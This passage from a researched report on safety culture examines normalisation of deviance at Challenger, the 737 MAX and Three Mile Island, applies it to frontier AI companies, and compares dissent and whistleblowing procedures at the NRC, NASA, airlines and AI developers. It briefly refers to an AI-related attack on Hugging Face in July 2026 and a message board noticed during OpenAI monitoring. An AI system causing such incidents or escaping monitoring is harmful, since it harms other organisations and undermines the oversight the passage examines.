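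| February 1984 | Two primary rings were damaged on one flight | Acceptable, because calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | In a joint at a booster's nozzle, the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup had eroded too | Marshall restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row |

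The 1984 decision left a margin of only about 5% between the worst predicted damage and the damage a ring had survived in the laboratory. The ring found in June 1985 had nearly twice the worst predicted damage.

Thiokol and Marshall's explanation was that the preflight test had missed a fault in that ring. Technicians tested the seals with compressed air, and putty could hide a faulty ring if the pressure was too low. Marshall therefore raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints. The higher pressure made a missed fault less likely, but the air also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas through such holes eroded the rings. The share of flights with damage to nozzle O-rings had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it reached 88% after the new one.

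Warnings also became shorter as they moved up NASA's hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing said that cold had increased the chance of gas getting past a primary O-ring. The one-page version for the top-level review did not mention temperature.

On 31 July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering. He called the policy of flying while looking for a solution "mistakenly accepted". He wrote that if the failure found in June happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. He asked Thiokol to set up a dedicated team immediately.

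Lund announced a task force three weeks later. The day before, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion. They described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but said it was safe to keep flying. By October, Boisjoly was complaining that the task force lacked support, and his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on its delays with the word "HELP!" Ebeling told other members of the task force that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. He told the commission that he had not voiced this concern "to the right people."

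Boisjoly's warning got further than most. Colleagues supported him, and his managers took the warning seriously enough to set up a task force. But the task force also let Thiokol and NASA treat the problem as being dealt with while shuttle flights continued.

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a member of the task force, wrote a memo proposing closure even though the team was still looking for a remedy. He later told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Marshall's managers later said this entry was an error.

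### Asked to prove the launch unsafe

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site discussed the cold in a telephone call, which the commission reconstructed from testimony. Lund recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. (He testified that he was "somewhat appalled" by the interpretation of the data.) Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said that NASA might be unable to launch until April with that limit.

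Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then changed the recommendation. When the call resumed and a Marshall manager asked for other views, nobody objected.

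Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly also thought that NASA had reversed the burden of proof.

When the evidence is uncertain, the decision can depend on which side has to prove its case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a joint will fail during a launch. A manager who requires 99% confidence that the launch is safe will delay it, while one who requires 99% confidence that it is unsafe will go ahead.

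Marshall's managers had reason to question Thiokol, which had certified the boosters for this flight less than three weeks earlier without mentioning the O-rings. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's comments had not made much difference to his thinking. The earlier certification justified asking Thiokol why it wanted a new limit, but it did not justify launching because the answer was inconclusive.

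The engineers' past agreement to keep flying also counted against them. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* says that Thiokol opposed this launch with the same data it had used to support earlier ones. Boisjoly took his main chart, word for word, from the August briefing that had concluded it was safe to continue. Each time engineers accept a danger with reservations, their managers have another reason to ask why they can't accept it again.

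Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, and the two most senior managers responsible for the launch did not hear about the dispute. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that his staff and Thiokol had resolved it. After the Challenger accident, he said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the Thiokol engineers were against launching. That may be true, but hindsight may have influenced his answer.

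The O-rings were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### What the charts left out

On a call before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of flights on which O-rings were damaged. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and someone pointed out that gas had got past a ring even at 75°F. But the comparison left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission found that O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

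The flight record is fairly strong evidence that temperature affected the damage. NASA never recovered the boosters from one warm flight. Seven of the other 23 flights had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among those seven is about 1 in 250.

However, the commission counted damage only in the joints between segments, as its list of damage shows. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the 19 warm flights with recovered boosters had damage, and the chance of finding it on all four cold flights rises to about 11%. The narrower count is probably more relevant, because the joint that failed was between segments and Boisjoly had said those joints should have priority. But the engineers would have had to separate the two types of joint to see such a clear pattern.

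The higher air pressure in the leak tests doesn't explain the pattern either. Technicians tested the joints between segments at the higher pressure before 15 flights, including all four cold ones. Those joints had damage on every cold flight but only two of the 11 warm ones.

Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, criticised the engineers for not showing the risk more convincingly. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* goes further and claims that a chart Tufte drew "would have saved the astronauts". In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues defend the engineers, who had asked for, but not received, data on the cause of the January 1985 damage. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he had testified soon after the accident that he had been trying to get more data since October.

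A chart that included the undamaged flights would have answered the objection about damage at 75°F. It probably wouldn't have removed all doubt, because it would have shown damage rather than failure, and all four cold flights had returned safely. Managers who had accepted damage for years could have believed the chart and still launched. The chart also couldn't have shown what would happen at 31°F, which was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight.

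Thiokol had more direct evidence from a laboratory test of whether a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Thiokol discussed such data the day before the launch, but Mulloy could point to two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither used a real joint. A better chart might have persuaded one more manager, and that could have been enough to change the decision.

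### Why survival weakens a warning

Mulloy's 24 successful flights sound like strong evidence that the shuttle was safe. But suppose each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

or about 62%. So even with a risk that high, a clean record was more likely than not.

The record should still change a manager's estimate of the risk a little. Suppose he initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. At the lower risk, the chance of 24 safe flights is about 98%. After seeing those flights, he should lower the probability that the risk is 1 in 50 from 50% to 39%. If the risk were 1 in 50, the chance of having only safe flights would fall below 5% after about 150 flights. Also, none of the 24 flights had launched at a temperature close to 31°F.

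The shuttle's record also included a lot of damage. If O-ring damage is ten times as likely on a dangerous design as on a safe one, then on the same starting assumptions, one flight that returns with a burnt ring should raise the manager's probability that the risk is 1 in 50 from 50% to about 91%. The safe landing lowers that figure only slightly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn doesn't make the next turn safer.

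Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people respond to near misses, in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could test whether the near misses themselves changed people's decisions. Dillon and Tinsley argue that managers treat near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk has not changed. A manager can therefore know the official probability of failure but no longer feel that it applies to him.

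*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. When considering hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs, people become more careful if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they see it as one that didn't happen. An engineer who reports that a pump "kept running despite a blocked valve" may therefore reassure the test lead, but he may become more cautious if she says that one more blocked valve would have flooded the rig.

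### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737 because modifying an existing aircraft was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to compensate. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare situations, then gave it more control over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

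People inside Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's safety processes identified risks, but that its culture overrode those processes under commercial pressure. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work. A congressional investigation found that when the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about certification, their managers overruled them.

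Boeing also relied on a clean record from a different aircraft. Kroll and colleagues explain that it told regulators the system's successful use in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. The tanker's record provided as little evidence about those differences as the shuttle's warm-weather flights did about a launch at 31°F.

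The gradual expansion of MCAS resembles what happened to the O-rings, but overriding known risks to save time and money is closer to a deliberate gamble than to the sincere mistake Vaughan described. The 737 MAX is therefore a less clear example of normalisation.

### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. They believe that it is the first sustained attempt to apply research on normalisation to companies developing the most advanced AI. They identify four mechanisms that they think made disasters more likely in the past and see in AI companies now:

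- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a source of delay. Those who want caution then have to prove their case.
- False assurance: when a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after release, the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good enough.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information, so a concern may not reach the person making the decision, even if nobody hides it.
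- Weakened oversight: companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety policies, and outsiders have less of the expertise needed to check them.

The argument is based on Challenger, the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators there had developed informal ways of dealing with minor faults. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

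The paper explains how a company could complete every safety procedure and still become less safe. If the procedures only compare a new model's behaviour with the last one's, for example, a series of small declines could pass every review.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the investigations were thorough because the cases were disasters. They acknowledge that the cases show how normalisation works, not how often it ends in failure. Successful organisations also have deadlines, divide up information and trust designs that have worked before. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests the dynamics are common, but if they are common in safe organisations too, finding them at an AI company is weak evidence of how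 likely a disaster is.

The evidence about AI companies is also indirect. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left and said that their companies put products first. They also cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that OpenAI's controls failed, but evidence of normalisation would have to include a series of earlier anomalies in which the company accepted a little more each time. In June, on-call staff decided not to stop a test after an alert, which could be one step in such a series or a single bad judgment.

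Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence fits companies learning under difficult conditions as well as it fits normalisation. They also accept that AI failures are harder to measure than damage to an O-ring, that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that they partly mix up companies and governments. They argue that awareness won't prevent normalisation if the pressures behind it remain, but concede that this is easier to say than to verify.

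### Telling drift from learning

Accepting known deviations is a normal part of engineering. Complicated machines rarely behave exactly as their designers expected, and a company that stopped work after every surprise would never finish a project. If tests show that a part can tolerate more than its specification allows, it is sensible to relax the specification.

The design of the shuttle's boosters was based mainly on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket. In March 1984, an engineer named George Morefield told Mulloy that gas had routinely reached Titan's O-rings through gaps in the putty during ground tests. Yet Titan had flown with more than a thousand such joints without a failure. Someone looking only at the accepted deviation could have predicted disaster for both rockets. Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, partly because its backup seal was not always effective.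 Comparing how the two joints worked, as he did, is a better guide than looking at their records alone.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell normalisation from learning in AI companies. Researchers would collect successive versions of the companies' safety policies and compare the changes with outside events. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest learning, and changes that follow a competitor's progress would suggest normalisation. Barkett and colleagues expect normalisation to make policies more permissive, and learning to leave the thresholds for dangerous capabilities "qualified or strengthened".

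A more permissive policy isn't always a sign of drift, because good evidence can show that a rule was too strict. The timing of a change may not show which explanation is right. If a rival releases a model in the same week that a company finishes a major safety test, a change in the company's policy could be a response to either. The researchers who judge whether a policy has become more permissive should therefore not know what happened just before the change.

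It would also help to know whether a company set its limits before it saw the results. If NASA had decided in 1981 to stop flying once heat reached a backup ring, it would have stopped in January 1985. Instead, it decided what was acceptable after inspecting the damage. A company's response to a failed prediction is also informative. The loss of 0.171 inches from one ring disproved, at least for nozzle joints, the calculation that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. That should have made NASA doubt its similar calculation for the other joints. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, raised this with Mulloy, who replied that Marshall had traced the failure to the leak test and changed the test.

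OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack looks more like learning, since the company paused some training and made more monitoring compulsory after new safety information emerged. But the attack would have been difficult to ignore because it had harmed another company and become public. Strange behaviour that harms nobody is a harder test of whether a company learns. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May could have been such a test, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident in July hadn't heard about it.

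## Internal procedures that require an answer to dissent

Whether a discovery like OpenAI's message board reaches an organisation's leaders often depends on who happens to take an interest in it. Some organisations try to leave less to chance by making rules about dissent. For example, they might let a junior employee stop the work or require a senior manager to answer an objection in writing.

### Organisations with few accidents

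In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what researchers now call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with surprisingly few serious accidents. They and their colleagues watched people at work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flights when he sees a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise his judgment afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong. Rank also mattered less in air traffic control at busy times, when colleagues gathered behind a hard-pressed controller to watch for problems he might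 miss.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned observations like these into general principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). One is deference to expertise, which means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions in a crisis. Another is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small lapse as a possible sign of something worse. They describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him at a ceremony.

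The Navy has given the sailor on deck the authority to stop operations himself, so he doesn't have to persuade a listener, find colleagues to repeat his point or reach someone more senior. An engineer who doubts a pump test can usually only ask for work to stop.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell which of the organisations' habits mattered. Suppose nine in ten hazardous organisations let junior staff stop work, and the practice makes no difference to safety. Researchers who visited three organisations with good records would still have a 73% chance of finding it in all three (0.9³). To learn whether it helps, they would also have to visit organisations with bad records.

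The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads too fast to contain. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that an accident can happen while every component works as intended. If nobody foresees a danger, nobody can warn of it, and rules about dissent can't help. But Kroll and colleagues also call it a misconception that famous disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. If they are right, there were usually warnings to which such rules could apply.

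Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining how the US military handled nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found many near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway, but a safeguard had nearly caused the sort of disaster it was meant to prevent. Sagan also argued that military units had reasons to hide their mistakes, and so learned less from them than the Berkeley group's work would suggest.

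Sagan's evidence shows that luck can account for much of a clean record, but the sailors' right to stop flights may still be useful. An organisation can have far fewer accidents than its peers and eventually have one anyway.

### Challenging the captain

Airlines began to adopt crew resource management around 1980, after several crashes in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed the problem. In 1978, for example, United 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew had mentioned the fuel but hadn't made clear how little was left. The training teaches captains to ask for information and junior crew to state concerns plainly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls "assertiveness training" a key tenet of crew resource management.

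Some airlines and hospitals also teach a two-challenge rule. A pilot who sees a danger says so, and repeats the warning more firmly if she gets no adequate reply. If that fails, she takes control of the aircraft. Under this rule, the first officer on Kalitta 808 should have taken control once the captain had dismissed the warnings. The rule would have helped less on Air New Zealand 901, because a crew member only asked where the mountain was.

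The evidence from trials is mixed. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more in a simulated operation after learning the rule. The study had no comparison group, so practice at the simulation might explain some of the gain. In a randomised trial by Raemer and colleagues (2016), a workshop on speaking up made no detectable difference to what experienced anaesthetists did in a simulated emergency. Trainees may have fewer habits to unlearn, or one workshop may be too little for anyone.

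Nobody has isolated the effect of crew resource management on the accident rate. In a 2006 review of evaluations, Salas and colleagues found that crews generally liked the training and often learned from it, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Flying has become much safer since 1980, but engines, navigation and ground-proximity alarms have improved too.

### Reporting a mistake without being punished

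On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped a crash. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send safety reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so reports go to an agency that has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions before they remove the name. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

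The system has received more than a million reports, but it can't show how often a mistake happens because reporting is voluntary. It also can't order an airline or an airport to change anything, and it doesn't have to give the reporter a ruling. That matters little when a pilot reports a confusing chart, since nobody has yet decided to keep the chart as it is. But an employee who thinks her employer has approved something dangerous needs a process that must rule on her objection and can order a change.

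### Disputing a decision at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants in the United States. Its staff can formally dispute a position the agency has already taken by filing a "differing professional opinion". The current rules, in a directive from NRC (2023), work like this:

1. The employee first talks to her supervisor or to the managers responsible for the position. The NRC expects this to settle most disputes, and nobody has to keep a record.
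2. She files a form that sets out the agency's position, her own view, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and some alternatives. She can also nominate people to review her case.
3. A programme manager checks that the dispute qualifies, and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement.
4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three, with one member from her list if she gave one. Its chair must be senior and can't be her boss or her boss's boss.
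5. The panel agrees a short summary of the issues with her, investigates, and writes a report with recommendations.
6. The head of the office that produced the disputed document makes a decision and sends it to her in writing with reasons.
7. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the Commission itself. That decision is final.

The time goals for steps three to six add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks (10 days for screening, 10 for a quick settlement, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision). The dissenter then has 15 days to appeal, and the agency aims to answer within another 77 days. The whole process could therefore take about 45 weeks even if every goal is met.

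Several of these rules address ways managers misjudge warnings. The panel must not consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives, so it can't dismiss her as a complainer. She and the panel agree on what the dispute is about, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question she didn't ask. The NRC tracks any follow-up work and keeps the file for 30 years, so an engineer who joins in 2040 can still look up a concern raised in 2026.

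An NRC employee who wants to hide her identity can give an unsigned form to a manager who agrees to act as her surrogate and carry messages to and from the panel. The NRC can't guarantee that her identity will stay secret, because members of the public can request its records. It refers completely anonymous objections to other offices, because a panel would have no way to question the employee.

The procedure is weakest at the sixth step. The panel is fairly independent, but its report isn't binding, and the person who decides normally runs the office whose work is in dispute, so they may be defensive about it. An appeal goes to someone more senior, but only after six months or more.

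The NRC also won't reconsider an issue it has already dealt with unless there is significant new information. This fits the principle that new evidence should count for more than repetition. The rule could leave an early mistake uncorrected, but probably not one like NASA's with the O-rings, where each newly damaged ring would have been new information.

A slow procedure also works poorly for a short-lived danger. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to ten days with only one. Repairs would take far longer, so the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. Under the 2023 time goals, an answer would take about three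 times as long as the 62 days.

The agency has two ways around this. Senior officials can act immediately on an objection that seems urgent for public safety. Staff can also object to a document while it is still a draft, through a separate procedure called non-concurrence. This can prevent a bad decision that a differing professional opinion could only reverse later.

Answering dissent thoroughly takes a lot of expert time. Three panel members who each spent half their time on a case for 75 business days would together use more than 22 working weeks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the NRC keep scaling its responses to the safety significance of each issue. That is sensible if the NRC can judge the significance before it investigates, but the significance is often what the dispute is about.

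### Few cases and a bad reputation

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, or two to three a year (NRC, 2014). The agency had issued 24 decisions, and one person had withdrawn their opinion. These figures show that most people who filed got an answer, but not how often the agency agreed with them.

They also don't show whether 28 is a healthy number. Suppose 20 serious disagreements arise in each of two agencies, and staff formally file two in each. In the first agency, managers settle the other 18 by talking with staff. In the second, staff are too afraid to pursue the other 18. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC report, accepts that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and so doesn't measure effectiveness.

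Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from surveys, documents and interviews with staff, managers, power companies and critics. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the other concerns. NASA, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only staff surveys to measure how well their own procedures worked. The FDA's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible, which suggests that staff trust a procedure more when they can see what happens to other people's objections.

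Many of Harrison's interviewees agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to state their views and get a response. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but it isn't a safety benefit. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can end up doing risk management for its own sake, and a dissent procedure that always ends in a polite refusal could be an example.

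Staff have also long feared that filing an objection would harm them. In a 1994 survey, 25% thought the climate for using the procedure was favourable and 40% did not, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), by the agency's inspector general, found the same fear. Only one of the seven offices reviewed had met the suggested deadlines, and some cases had lasted years.

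Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had formally objected, probably through the agency's non-concurrence procedure. About three quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% said they had missed promotions, and 25% said they had suffered verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before it decided.

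These are the objectors' own accounts, and some may have blamed the objection for a bad review they would have received anyway. The inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings fell after they objected, but couldn't show that the objections were the cause. That would require checking how often ratings fell among similar staff who hadn't objected.

The NRC's own study, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that many people who had used the two procedures believed they had suffered for it. The agency blacked out the percentages because so few people had filed objections that the figures might have identified them.

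In the published results of a 2015 survey of all NRC staff, about 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures and 15% said they would not. Of the unwilling group, 82% cited fear of negative consequences, which is about 12% of all staff. A third thought that using the procedures damaged a career, and half didn't know. But 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45% in 1998, though there had been no significant change since 2009. Staff seem to have found it much easier to voice a concern than to submit it through a formal procedure.

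According to the study, its data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment". David Lochbaum, who had asked for the study's release, disagreed in an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists titled *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). The NRC defines a chilled environment as one where the belief that speaking up will be discouraged or punished isn't isolated. A third of staff shared that belief, which gives Lochbaum some support. But most of the same staff said they felt safe speaking up, so the chill may have been strongest around the formal procedures.

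Some members of the group that conducted the study thought a new policy against reprisal was unnecessary or inappropriate. But in 2019 NRC officials were preparing options for staff to report retaliation, and the 2023 directive refers to a policy for handling such reports.

### NASA's rules after Columbia

Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of Columbia's wing failed partly because it went outside the mission's chain of command. The board that investigated the accident recommended a technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, which report outside the programmes they oversee.

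NASA also has a rule for individual disagreement. A team member who hears a proposed decision can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager set out the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and more senior management decides. NASA must document the decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the agency's head. This rule would have given Rocha a recognised way to take his objection past the managers who had refused him. He would still have had to use it, and he never sent the email in which he called their decision wrong.

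Boeing's Starliner flight in June 2024 tested whether NASA would give doubts more weight than it had in 2003. Helium leaked and several thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's experts disagreed among themselves. On 24 August, NASA decided to return the capsule empty, without requiring those who doubted the thrusters to prove that they would fail. It said that the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts didn't meet its safety requirements for human spaceflight.

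Starliner landed safely two weeks later, but one safe landing is little evidence that the doubts were mistaken. NASA also had an easier choice than it had with Columbia, because it could see that the thrusters had failed and a SpaceX capsule could take the astronauts home. Before the launch, under the same rules, managers had judged a known helium leak small enough to accept.

### When more reports are a good sign

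Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts when they did. They used records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for many American public companies. A manager who sees complaints rise is therefore not necessarily seeing the company get worse.

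An invented example shows how this could happen. One company has 100 problems, and staff report 60% of them. Another has 60 problems, and staff report 30%. If each company fixes everything it hears about, the first receives 60 reports and has 40 problems left, while the second receives 18 reports and has 42 left. The first company had more problems and received more than three times as many reports, but it is slightly less likely to end up in court because fewer of its problems remain.

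However, the study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies with honest managers may both receive more reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. If so, a hotline might achieve nothing at a company whose managers ignore complaints. Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment or theft rather than technical hazards. The result gives companies a reason to doubt that a hotline that receives few reports is a good one, but they can't use it to predict how many accidents a dissent channel will prevent.

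### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024. In its 2025 safety framework, it tells staff to use that policy if they think the company is breaking the framework, and promises to track and investigate such reports. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer, and regular updates to the board on substantial breaches. Google DeepMind's parent company has a general code of conduct that directs employees with concerns to managers, personnel staff or an ethics helpline.

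Both frameworks commit the company to receiving and investigating reports, but neither requires it to give the employee written reasons by a set date, as the NRC's directive does. Both also focus on breaches of the company's own policy. An employee who thinks the policy is too weak, or that a test within the rules is dangerous, isn't reporting a breach. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring may have been in that position.

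*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that adopted the best existing governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%.

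Two of the gaps matter particularly to dissenters. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. If an employee doesn't know who can stop a model's release, she can't be sure her warning has reached that person.

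Stelling and colleagues scored documents, checking whether a commitment was present but not how good it was. They acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework describes. A company's score therefore doesn't establish whether its chief executive is attentive or whether it follows its own rules.

California has made one kind of internal channel compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) named clear whistleblower protections as one of the main ways to increase transparency about AI, though it didn't endorse any bill. The state's SB 53 became law that September and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give certain employees a way to report a danger anonymously. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its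 investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report.

This duty goes further than the two frameworks because the employee must receive updates and directors must see her report. But the updates don't have to give reasons, so a company could write "we are still investigating" for several months without explaining why it thinks a model is safe. The channel is only for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A technician without those responsibilities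 may notice a flaw first but have no right to use the channel. An employee who thinks a test has poor monitoring may also find it hard to say that the danger is specific.

| Procedure | What the person who speaks gets back | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule | An immediate spoken reply, or permission to act | Simulations, with mixed results |
| Aviation incident reporting | No ruling | More than a million reports |
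| NRC differing professional opinion | A written decision with reasons, and an appeal | 28 filed from 2004 to 2014 |
| NASA formal dissent | A documented decision, and an appeal | Staff surveys |
| OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks | A promise to investigate | No figures in the frameworks |
| SB 53 internal channel | Monthly updates | No duty to publish figures |

AI companies could make their channels easier to judge by publishing how many concerns they receive, how long they take to answer and how many concerns lead to a change. A low count would be hard to interpret, as it is at the NRC. But if a company received no reports in a year when hundreds of its staff signed open letters, it would learn that those staff didn't trust the channel.

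### A dissent channel for a government AI project

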